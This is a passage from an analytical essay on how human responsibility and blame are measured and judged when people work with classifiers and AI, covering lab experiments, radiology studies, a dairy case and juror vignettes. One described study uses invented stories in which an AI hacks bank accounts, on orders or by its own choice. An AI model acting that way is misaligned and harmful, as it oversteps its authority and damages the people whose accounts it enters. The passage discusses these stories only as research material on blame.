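Their rule is therefore reasonable for deciding who must explain an unflagged error and try to prevent the next one, but it is not a good test of blame. A better test is whether different thresholds would have produced fewer or less serious errors without unacceptable drawbacks, which is close to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's question.

In their other case study, the result depends heavily on the human standard. They took essays that two people had graded, replaced one of the graders with GPT-4, and compared the new totals with the original ones. Agreement was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and they report the difference from 1, or 0.522, as the degree of blameworthiness. But the correct grade was the sum of the two original human scores, unless an expert had settled a large disagreement. Without an expert's ruling, the human graders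 couldn't be wrong, and any departure from their total counted against the new system. The 0.522 therefore measures how much the new grades differed from the old ones, which is not necessarily how much worse they were.

With real people, flagged errors can be avoidable too, because people may decide differently when an AI defers to them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions. The AI showed its prediction for some conditions and a message that it was deferring to the clinician for others. The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that this message did not express an opinion about the patient.

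Among conditions for which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians working without AI failed to treat 31 percent of the conditions that needed treatment. When the AI withheld its prediction and deferred to them, they failed to treat 42 percent. Their rate of unnecessary treatment hardly changed. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions for which the AI showed a prediction.

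If the AI's message only added omissions and never prevented any, about a quarter of the missed treatments (11 out of 42) would not have happened without it. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's scheme would assign those to the AI and the designer and the rest to the clinicians. But the experiment can't show which omissions belong to which group, and neither could a hospital investigating one patient's death. The hospital would know that the doctor was asked and made the decision, and that there was perhaps a one in four chance she would have treated the patient without the AI.

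## What people did when a classifier advised them

Douer and Meyer ran two experiments to find out how far real people depart from the ideal inspector.

Sixty students at Tel Aviv University, most of them from the engineering faculty, took part in the first experiment. Half judged rectangles with a d′ of 1 and half with a d′ of 2.3. Everyone judged 100 parts with one classifier and then 100 with the other. The first 50 with each classifier were practice, so that participants could learn how reliable the lights were, and the other 50 counted towards their score. Each rectangle appeared in a new position so that nobody could mark a cutoff on the screen with a finger. After every click, the screen showed whether the answer was right. Participants received about $12, and one in each group won another $29 in a lottery that favoured high scores.

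The second experiment had 30 participants, all with a d′ of 1. Both of their classifiers had a d′ of 2.3, but one used the matched criterion of 1 and the other the mismatched criterion of 0.03.

The table compares the average participant with the ideal inspector. The gap is the distance, in standard deviations, between the cutoffs after a green light and after a red one.

| Participants' d′ | Classifier | Ideal share | Measured share | Ideal gap | Measured gap |
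|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d′ of 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | d′ of 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | d′ of 1 | 87% | 85% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | d′ of 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 (second experiment) | d′ of 2.3, matched | 12% | 43% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 (second experiment) | d′ of 2.3, mismatched | 73% | 85% | 5.0 | 0.7 |

Participants' measured share of responsibility changed in the directions the model predicted. The better classifier lowered it by 31 points among participants with weak eyesight and by 25 among those with sharp eyesight. Sharper eyesight raised it by 8 to 14 points. The mismatched criterion roughly doubled it, in line with the model's least intuitive prediction.

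But participants with weak eyesight took nearly four times their ideal share when they used the better classifier, and the second experiment repeated this result. The small number of parts can't explain it, because an ideal inspector's measured share over only 50 parts would average about 9 percent, which is even lower than 12 percent.

### Too little weight on the light

With the better, matched classifier, these participants set their cutoffs at about −1 after red and +1 after green, when the best cutoffs were −1.95 and +1.95. An inspector who did this consistently would have a share of about 47 percent, so the cutoffs alone could account for the whole excess. She would earn about 652 points per 1,000 parts, compared with 700 for following the light every time. The participants' combined sensitivity was also lower than the classifier's alone, at 2.0 compared with 2.3, so they would have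 done better to ignore the rectangles.

Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own abilities compared with the classifier's. Cutoffs of −1 and +1 would be right for someone with a d′ of about 1.95, so the participants did act as if their eyesight were almost twice as good as it was. But the same cutoffs would be right for someone who judged her own eyesight correctly and thought the classifier had a d′ of only 1.2. We can't tell from the participants' clicks which mistake they made. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they at least knew the classifier was better. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in the second experiment rated the matched classifier's ability to tell the parts apart at 5.9 and their own at 4.1.

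They may also have wanted to feel useful. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that people follow some of a decision aid's advice but also try to contribute, possibly because they see the task as teamwork, and that this usually makes the result worse. The payoffs also gave participants little reason to defer to the classifier. Always following the better classifier would have added about 2.4 points over the 50 scored parts, worth roughly ten US cents in the lottery.

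Inconsistent answers also raise the score. An inspector who used the ideal cutoffs but clicked at random on 15 percent of parts would have a share of about 44 percent, close to what Douer and Meyer measured. Her combined sensitivity would be about 1.8, while a consistent inspector with cutoffs of −1 and +1 would reach 2.1. The participants' average of 2.0 would fit a mixture of misplaced cutoffs and occasional slips, but differences between participants could also produce it. Individual cutoffs are also hard to estimate because the better classifier wrongly flags only about four of the 50 parts.

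Participants with sharp eyesight also underused the better classifier, moving their cutoffs only about two thirds as far apart as they should have. They still benefited from it, reaching a combined sensitivity of 2.6, compared with 2.3 for either alone and an ideal of 3.0.

Participants made a different kind of mistake with the mismatched classifier. The ideal inspector accepts practically every part that gets a green light, but participants rejected those longer than about +0.6, a cutoff that scraps about 14 percent of the intact parts with a green light. They had seen only about 11 green lights during practice, which isn't many for learning that green is almost never wrong. After a red light, their cutoff was −0.1, close to the ideal of −0.4. Most parts got a red light, so participants' overall share was fairly close to the prediction. The overall share alone therefore doesn't show how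 badly they used green.

### How participants rated their own contribution

After working with each classifier, participants said how much they had used its lights, whether they had relied on them more than on their own eyes, and whether they could have done as well without the lights. Douer and Meyer combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning a larger contribution by the participant. Participants with weak eyesight gave themselves 4.3 with the weaker classifier and 2.5 with the better one, while those with sharp eyesight gave themselves 4.9 and 3.9. In the second experiment, the averages were 4.2 with the mismatched classifier and 2.3 with the matched one.

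Douer and Meyer's conclusion that people judged their contribution quite accurately seems too strong. They compared the ratings with the measured shares after normalizing both, which removes any general tendency to claim too much or too little. The normalized averages were identical in the second experiment, but it had only two conditions, and the usual ways of normalizing make any two pairs of numbers identical if both pairs are in the same order. The ratings show that people noticed when they were contributing more, but not that they knew how much they contributed.

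Douer and Meyer also used a mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the routes it may have taken. In the first experiment, 71 percent of the conditions' effect on the self-ratings ran through three intermediate factors: how good participants thought the classifier was, how good they thought they were themselves, and what share they had actually taken. Their opinion of the classifier carried half of this indirect effect, and their actual share carried less than a third. In the second experiment, their opinion of the classifier carried about three quarters. (The comparison somewhat favours opinions, since these came from the same questionnaire as the self-ratings, while the measured share came from 50 noisy decisions.)

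Those opinions were a poor guide to sensitivity. Participants in the second experiment rated the mismatched classifier 3.6 for its ability to tell parts apart and the matched one 5.9, although both had a d′ of 2.3. They seem to have reacted to how often the light was wrong, which was for about 39 percent of parts with the mismatched classifier and 12.5 percent with the matched one. The weak classifier in the first experiment was wrong for 31 percent of parts and was rated 3.9. So if an accident investigator asks an inspector how much she relied on the light, her answer may largely reflect how many mistakes she remembers it making.

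In a separate question, participants rated whether a human who uses the system remains responsible for the classification. Those with weak eyesight rated this at 4.3 for the better classifier, well above the 2.5 they gave their own contribution. The two scores measure different things, but the word "responsible" quite possibly made participants think of the inspector's duties as well as her influence.

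### A correlation from six averages

Across the six rows of the table, the correlation between the ideal and measured shares is 0.98. Douer and Meyer cite this as evidence that the model describes both ideal and real behaviour.

Six averages are a thin basis for that. They come from 90 people, each of whom contributed to two of them, and two of the rows repeat the same condition. Averaging also hides how much individuals differed. More importantly, a correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, even if the line is far from the one on which prediction and measurement are equal. The line that best fits these six points is

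measured share = 37% + 0.58 × ideal share

If the relationship held down to zero, an operator who ideally contributed nothing would still have a share of 37 percent. The model's predictions differ from the measured shares by 17 percentage points on average. Guessing 66 percent for every group, the average of the six measurements, would give an average error of 16 points, but nobody could have known that figure in advance. The model also ranked the groups very well, which a single guess could not have done.

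The model's errors are largest in the case that matters most for policy, when the machine is much better at the task than the person. Douer and Meyer's participants with weak eyesight contributed 43 to 46 percent alongside a much better classifier, and made the results worse. This conflicts with Douer and Meyer's argument that a person's unique contribution will almost inevitably be small in such cases. It would be safer to say that the person can contribute little that would help.

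### Advising and supervising

The light in these experiments gave advice, whereas many automated systems make the decision themselves while a person supervises. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) compared the two roles in a signal detection experiment with 400 participants. People tended to contribute less to the outcome when they supervised the automation's decisions than when it advised them. Saad and Meyer had adapted an existing model of human contribution to account for how a system presents the automation's role, and participants generally behaved as the adapted model predicted.

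This complicates Douer and Meyer's view that a human can have the same causal responsibility whether they authorize attacks or are able to abort them. An ideal operator could achieve the same results in either role, but real operators may not. If a factory lets the classifier sort the parts and asks its inspectors to step in when necessary, the inspectors could have less influence but still be answerable for the same errors.

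Results can improve when people have less influence over them. The participants with weak eyesight would have earned more points if they had overruled the better classifier less often, so a supervising role might have helped them. With a poor classifier, intervening less often would let more mistakes through.

### Radiologists

The students were new to their task and had little at stake, but some radiologists, who have years of training, make a similar mistake. In an experiment with professional radiologists, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's evidence as unrelated to their own. That assumption holds in the factory, but not when a person and an AI examine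 the same X-ray. Someone who then counts the AI's agreement as new evidence will become too confident.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares these radiologists with participants in another experiment, who saw a plain recommendation from the AI instead of a probability. Both groups gave weight to their own initial assessments even though the AI was often more accurate, and both neglected its advice to some extent.

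Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these errors, hospitals should usually give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, also argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), he described the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

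The clearest evidence of dependence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first 10 suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating in about 80 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

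A low score on wrong suggestions does not prove that someone relied on the AI too much, since even an ideal inspector with weak eyesight would accept most false alarms. It is more revealing to count the correct suggestions as well as the wrong ones. At the rates above, the inexperienced readers would classify about 62 percent of the 40 later mammograms correctly, compared with about 70 percent if they had copied every suggestion. They made errors on a fifth of the mammograms for which the AI was right and on most of those for which it was wrong. The very experienced readers would classify about 71 percent correctly, hardly better than copying.

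Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also found that experience protects people from being misled by false alarms. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. Each read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the three inexperienced readers were certain there was none in 63 percent of readings without AI but only 23 percent with it. The three very experienced readers were certain in 63 percent of readings either way.

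The AI also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69 percent of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Because Kim and colleagues chose the scans so that half contained a false alarm, the experiment can't show whether the gains would outweigh the harm in ordinary practice.

Some of this deference may have little to do with trust. Two of Kim and colleagues' readers said the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted. For them, an alarm raises the probability of disease and also makes a miss worse. The ResQu model's assumptions rule out the second effect.

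Other experiments also find that wrong advice can mislead trainees. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, residents who saw a wrong AI estimate changed the patient's management to match it in 19.4 percent of the cases they had classified correctly.

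All such findings depend on knowing when the AI was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a classifier. According to the labels in a public database, the students were right 60 percent of the time alone and 65 percent with the classifier. The classifier was right 70 percent of the time, so these novices too would have done better to copy it. But an independent panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78 to 81 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether the students seemed to rely too much on the classifier's positive or negative verdicts depended on how Baltay and colleagues treated the indeterminate images.

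### In a working hospital system

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans from a hospital system, about half of them taken after the system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. In the later scans, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in 8.9 percent, and neither did in 87.8 percent. The AI alone found one in 1.7 percent, and the radiologist alone in 1.6 percent. By the ResQu formula, the radiologists' share of causal responsibility was about 38 percent, although they disagreed with the AI on only 3.3 percent of scans.

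That share probably understates their influence. They were looking at the same scans as the AI, so they would often have reached the same diagnosis without it. The proportion of scans in which they diagnosed a clot hardly changed, from 10.1 percent before the AI was introduced to 10.3 percent after. Either the AI changed few diagnoses, or it added about as many clot diagnoses as it removed.

Radiologists rejected nearly 30 percent of the AI's positive findings at first and about 12 percent by the second year. If nothing else changed, the radiologists' share of responsibility would have fallen from about 48 to 35 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't say whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking it carefully. Fear of liability for a missed clot could also have contributed to the drop in rejections.

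The AI's developer also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. The quarter of radiologists who did this least did it for 8 percent of alerts, and the quarter who did it most did it for 45 percent. Both groups agreed with about 81 percent of the AI's positive findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group may have bypassed the AI and relied on their own judgement, while the second examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. The two groups also agreed with its negative findings at similar rates, so their human shares would be much the same.

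## How observers divide the blame

Managers, investigators or jurors who had no part in the original decision usually judge whether an operator was at fault. Researchers have studied how such observers judge a person who worked with an automated system. They have done this in one factory, in the laboratory and in online experiments with invented cases.

### A ruined tank of milk

Douer and colleagues calculated a human share of zero in a cheese factory with 30 milk tanks, each holding enough for about four hours of production. About once a month, one tank's sensor short-circuits and wrongly reports that the tank is empty. An operator who trusts the alert flushes the tank with detergent and ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels, or roughly $1,500. Checking the tank first takes 15 minutes, and if it is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

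The operator has some evidence of his own, because he connects the pipes for milk deliveries and may remember which tanks he filled recently. Operators at the factory estimated that they would judge a tank correctly nine times in ten. But 99.975 percent of the alerts are right, so even when the operator believes the tank still has milk in it, the probability that it is empty is 99.775 percent. The expected loss is about 11 shekels if he flushes the tank and about 748 if he checks it, so he should still flush it.

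Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the factory: an operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. They asked each person to rate, from 0 to 100 percent, how responsible the operator in the incident was for the loss. In one incident, an operator trusted a false alert on a busy morning and ruined milk worth 10,000 shekels. The shift manager, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier, was out of the room. The operator surveyed thought the one in the incident had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four held him fully or almost fully responsible.

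The supervisor and the two managers were more lenient about an operator who ruined 2,000 shekels' worth of milk in a tank filled some hours earlier. They held him only partly responsible, while the production worker's view did not change. The loss was smaller and the alert was more believable, so we can't tell which made them more lenient.

In the remaining incident, an operator doubted an alert because he thought he had filled the tank two hours earlier. He went to check and found it empty, and the delay cost the factory 750 shekels. Most of the five observers approved of his decision to check, although under the model he should have trusted the alert. The supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still held him responsible for the delay.

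Douer and colleagues compare these ratings to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. They also call the answers anecdotal, which is fair because only one person from each job responded. The respondents' jobs may have influenced their ratings. The production worker, for instance, has to clean up after such mistakes. A rating of 100 percent also does not necessarily contradict a share of zero. Choosing the right response to an alert is the operator's job, so his colleagues may have been rating his role responsibility, which the model does not measure.

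The zero is also an average over many alerts, so it does not show whether he was right to trust a particular one. Checking is worthwhile if the probability that the tank still has milk, multiplied by 5,040, exceeds the probability that it is empty, multiplied by 750. The odds that it has milk must therefore be better than 750/5,040, or about 0.15 to 1. After an alert they are only about 1 to 4,000. To justify checking, the operator's own evidence would have to favour milk in the tank by about 600 to 1 (0.15 × 4,000), but a memory that is right nine times in ten favours it by only 9 to 1.

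A clear memory of having just filled the tank might be strong enough. A freshly filled tank also holds more milk, and with 10,000 shekels at stake, odds of 300 to 1 would be enough. Suppose the operator never forgets a tank he has just filled, and false alerts are equally likely at any time in the four hours that a tank lasts, so that one in eight comes within half an hour of filling. His memory would then give odds of at least 300 to 1 if he wrongly remembered filling the tank at no more than one true alert in 2,400. The control room gets about 144 true alerts a day, so that allows about one such mistake every 17 days. Some operators may well be that reliable.

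In the 10,000-shekel incident, however, it was the absent manager who had this memory. The supervisor who answered the questionnaire said that the operator could have called the manager back to ask. But calling before every flush would save an average of only 1.3 shekels per alert, so a call would hardly be worth making unless the operator already suspected something. If the screen had shown when each tank was last filled, the operator would have had the manager's evidence without calling.

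### Watching someone else use a classifier

In the dairy, the people who judged the operator differed in their jobs as well as their point of view. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, removed that difference by assigning roles at random. They gave 60 engineering students, working in pairs, the quality-control task with the rectangles. One member of each pair inspected the parts while the other sat behind and could see the rectangle, the light, the click and the result. All inspectors had a d′ of 1, and each pair worked with both classifiers. Afterwards, both members rated the inspector's contribution from 1 to 7.

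| | Classifier d′ = 1 | Classifier d′ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal human share | 69% | 12% |
| Measured human share | 81% | 49% |
| Inspectors' rating of their own contribution | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the inspector's contribution | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both groups noticed that the inspectors contributed less with the better classifier, but the observers saw a smaller difference in both contribution and reliance. On a final scale where 4 meant that the inspector had relied on both classifiers equally and 7 meant far more reliance on the better one, the inspectors' average rating was 6.2 and the observers' was 5.0. This may be because reliance is hard to see from outside. If an inspector rejects a longish part after a red light, an observer can't tell whether she would have accepted it after a green one.

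Douer and Meyer conclude that observers such as managers may give too much weight to the user's contribution, but the ratings are weak evidence for this. Averaged over both classifiers, observers and inspectors gave almost the same scores, and with the weaker classifier, observers gave the inspectors slightly less credit than the inspectors gave themselves. If 1 on the scale meant 0 percent and 7 meant 100, with equal steps between them, the observers' 3.1 for the better classifier would be 35 percent and the inspectors' 2.5 would be 25 percent. The measured share was 49 percent, so the observers' rating would be closer. Participants may not have used the scale this way, but nothing in the numbers shows that the observers were wrong rather than the inspectors.

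The experiment gives clearer evidence that people misjudge the classifier. The weaker of the two classifiers was exactly as good as the inspectors, but they rated its ability at about 3.7 and their own at 4.3. Observers rated it 5.0 if they saw it first and 3.6 if they saw the better one first. A manager's opinion of a classifier may also depend on which others she has seen.

### A human partner or a machine

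In the pairs experiment, no one was harmed and the students rated contribution, not blame. Researchers mostly study blame with vignettes, short invented stories that participants read and judge. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020), an influential early example, described cars with two drivers, one who drives and one who steps in to correct mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and in each story the car kills a pedestrian.

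When one driver was on a safe course and the other wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants rated the one who swerved about 60 points higher on 100-point scales of blame and causal responsibility. It hardly mattered whether that driver was a human or a machine. When the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and participants rated the machine about 17 points lower than the human. They rated a machine main driver 57 when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was a machine, although it did the same thing in both stories.

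Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied how much responsibility people assign to a human who works with an AI. In four experiments, 1,801 people were given stories in which a bank employee and a partner processed loan applications. The partner was an AI system for some participants and a human colleague for others. An audit later found that the team had made a mistake, but the stories did not say which of them had made it. Participants divided the responsibility using a slider, where 100 meant that it was all the employee's. In some versions, they imagined being the employee themselves.

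| What the team did wrong | Employee | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminated between applicants | Participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified customers' finances | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| Put wrong numbers on files | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Lent more than customers could repay | Participant | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminated between applicants | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
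| Discriminated between applicants | Participant | 56 | 45 |

Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was a human, even when they were judging themselves. But they used a slider, on which raising one party's share lowers the other's, so the same result could equally be described as leniency towards the AI. In the first row, participants still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, compared with 59 percent for a human colleague.

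Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. In their account, people think an AI works within limits set by others, and expect the human to be the one who can question or overrule it. In the experiment with the falsified finances and the wrong file numbers, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for 5 of the 12 points that separated the two kinds of team. But participants gave those ratings just after dividing the responsibility, so they may have chosen them partly to justify that division.

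### Swapping the roles

The bank stories don't specify what each partner did. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, specified each partner's actions and then swapped the roles. In one pair of stories, a person orders an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts and the AI does so, or an AI gives the order and a person carries it out. In another pair, the order is only to make money, and the partner who receives it decides to hack. A different group of 50 to 90 people read each story and rated the two parties separately, so a higher score for one did not force a lower score for the other. These are the average blame ratings, out of 100.

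| What the party did | When a human did it | When an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked because of that order | 87 | 47 |
| Ordered the other to make money, without mentioning hacking | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack in order to make money | 94 | 74 |

Observers gave the human 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI for the same conduct. They also rated the human as more of a cause of the loss, by 13 to 26 points. Their causal ratings therefore depended on the kind of agent as well as on what it did, which makes them a poor check on a calculated human share.

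The table also shows that a person can get less blame than an AI. A user who asked only for money scored 50, compared with 74 for the AI that chose to steal it. Carro and Lagnado found almost the same scores, 49 and 73, when the AI also chose the goal.

A further version of the study added the company that had developed the AI. In one scenario, the company had ignored a security test showing that the system could attack banks; in the other, it had skipped such tests. Participants rated the company as a major cause in both scenarios. They rated the user lower than when the company was left out, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. A juror who hears only about the operator and the machine may therefore blame the operator more than one who also hears about the developer.

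An inspector who rejects a part after a red light is in some ways like the person who hacks on an AI's instructions. But the red light gives the inspector a good reason to reject the part, while anyone ought to know that hacking is wrong even when an AI instructs it. The 87 points therefore may not predict how people would judge the inspector.

### When the person does less

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) used a case closer to the inspector's. A legal recommendation had given too little weight to mitigating information, and 300 adults rated a human reviewer and an AI on scales from 1 to 7. For a third of them, the AI had only found and organized documents. For another third, it had written a recommendation that the reviewer could examine and change. For the rest, it had done most of the analysis, and the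 reviewer had mainly checked for obvious procedural errors.

| The AI's part | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Organized documents | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Wrote a recommendation | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Did most of the analysis | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The reviewer's responsibility score fell as the AI did more, but Liu and Li can't tell which change mattered because they varied three things at once: what the AI could do, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily she could intervene. Their records also don't show why 18 other people dropped out of the sample, or whether those people had already read a story. The scale combines blame with legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors, so the reviewer's score may have fallen partly because the story gave her a narrower job.

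This finding may be compatible with the bank experiments, in which working with an AI increased the person's responsibility, because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared AI and human partners in the same job, whereas Liu and Li varied the job of a person working with an AI. A reviewer who only checks for procedural errors could get less blame than one who does the whole analysis, but more than she would if a human assistant had done the AI's work. This explanation remains untested because Liu and Li's experiment didn't include a human assistant. The car results also fit it, since participants blamed the machine less when there was a human backup driver, who has a duty to step in.

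Observers do not always blame the human more than the machine. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham tested 628 people with stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which both the human and the machine acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and the effect was as strong for machines as for humans. More blame for one party also meant less for the other. A machine may still be judged less harshly than a human even when it clearly acts on its own. Carro and Lagnado found that an AI that chose to hack without anyone suggesting it scored 20 points less than a human who did so. They also cite earlier studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the human less than the system.

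People inside a situation also may not judge it as readers do. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone, and their ratings of the AI's responsibility stayed the same however few actions the AI let them choose from.

### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

These experiments varied the parties' roles and mistakes but not the machine's accuracy, which is central to the human's share of the blame. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Grayson Baird and colleagues told some participants how accurate the machine was. Members of the public acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682 participants), according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

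AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage of participants who sided with the patient after a radiologist missed an abnormality. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Some participants heard nothing about AI, while others learned that an AI had also missed the abnormality or had found it. Some also learned how often the AI was wrong.

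| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are wrong | 49% | 73% |

The share of participants who sided with the patient was 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when the story did not mention AI. Telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were wrong eliminated this increase. For lung cancer, telling them either error rate also shifted opinion toward the radiologist, but only by 6 or 7 points. With about 136 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

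Observers can reasonably judge a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality after an alarm, because she had more evidence that it was there. But jurors in a trial over such a miss see only an alarm that proved to be right, not the false alarms that she correctly dismissed. Knowing the classifier's error rate gives them some idea of how many there were.

The rate can also help her more than it should. If half of the AI's alarms are right, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. If missing a bleed is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, then by the rule for the best criterion she should overrule the alarm only if what she sees on the scan is at least 20 times as common in patients without a bleed as in patients with one. Even a good classifier's alarms are often wrong when the condition is rare, so a 50 percent rate doesn't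 mean that the AI is poor.

The other rate has a similar problem. If 1 percent of scans show a bleed, a program that cleared every scan would be wrong in only 1 percent of its all-clears. A juror who hears that figure without the base rate can't tell whether the AI is excellent or useless, or whether its miss shows that the bleed was hard to see. Baird and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for their results, that reminding people that an AI makes mistakes may make them more forgiving of a radiologist's mistake.

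Members of the same team then tested whether the way a radiologist uses the AI matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI alarm for a brain bleed. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Seventy-five percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53 percent when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

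Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* used the same hypothetical case as before. The two figures are close to the earlier 73 percent for a radiologist who overruled the AI and 56 percent for one without AI, so reading the scan twice seems to have removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI. Participants probably took the extra reading as a sign of care. A second reading may also have practical value, since a radiologist who has recorded her own opinion first can show that she did not just ignore the alarm or copy the AI. But the patient suffered the same harm, and the experiment did not test whether radiologists who read twice miss fewer bleeds. The effect of a second reading is also unknown when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

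### Blame that the machine cannot carry

The radiology jurors judged one person. Many cases have several possible defendants, and some jurors would also blame the machine if the law allowed it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated where that blame goes. Each of 199 Americans judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. After learning that an AI cannot legally be at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

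In the first round, 36 percent of participants gave some of the fault to the AI. When these participants had to reassign that share, part of it often went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and found it in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

An example shows why the method matters. Suppose a juror gives 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 20 to the user, 40 to the company and 30 to the AI. If she removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, the victim, user and company get about 14, 29 and 57 percent. The victim's share has risen although she thinks no worse of him. Whether or not this counts as leakage, a court that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault would now award him 86 percent of his loss instead of 90.

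Nguyen and colleagues also taught participants how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and showed them the resulting sums on a live calculator. Some participants learned of rules under which a small change in the percentages can deprive the victim of all compensation or make one defendant liable for everything. They rarely changed their answers. Those who did gave a new argument about the facts as their reason and did not mention the rule or the money.

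The user's position in these stories is similar to an operator's, and Nguyen and colleagues liken the leakage to the "moral crumple zone", in which the human closest to a machine takes the blame for its failure. But participants could also blame the company, and in many cases they assigned the AI's share of the fault to it.

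## Whether a small causal share means little blame

In the dairy's costliest incident, four of the five respondents held the operator fully or almost fully responsible, although his share under the ResQu model was zero. Douer and colleagues warn that managers may unjustifiably blame operators who "rightly trusted the automated system". Douer and Meyer similarly warn that an operator of autonomous weapons who is called responsible despite contributing very little may face unjustified liability and may blame herself.

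The argument that a small causal share means little blame has three steps. First, the classifier's output almost settles what a sensible operator will do, so her share of the decision is small. Second, a small share means she contributed little to the outcome. Third, blame requires a contribution, so someone who contributed little deserves little blame.

The dairy operator probably did deserve little blame, but this argument doesn't show it. Anyone who saw the alert could predict that he would flush the tank, but predictable choices can still make a difference, and the milk would have survived if he had checked it instead. Similarly, we give a cashier who never steals credit for her honesty, even though her behavior is predictable.

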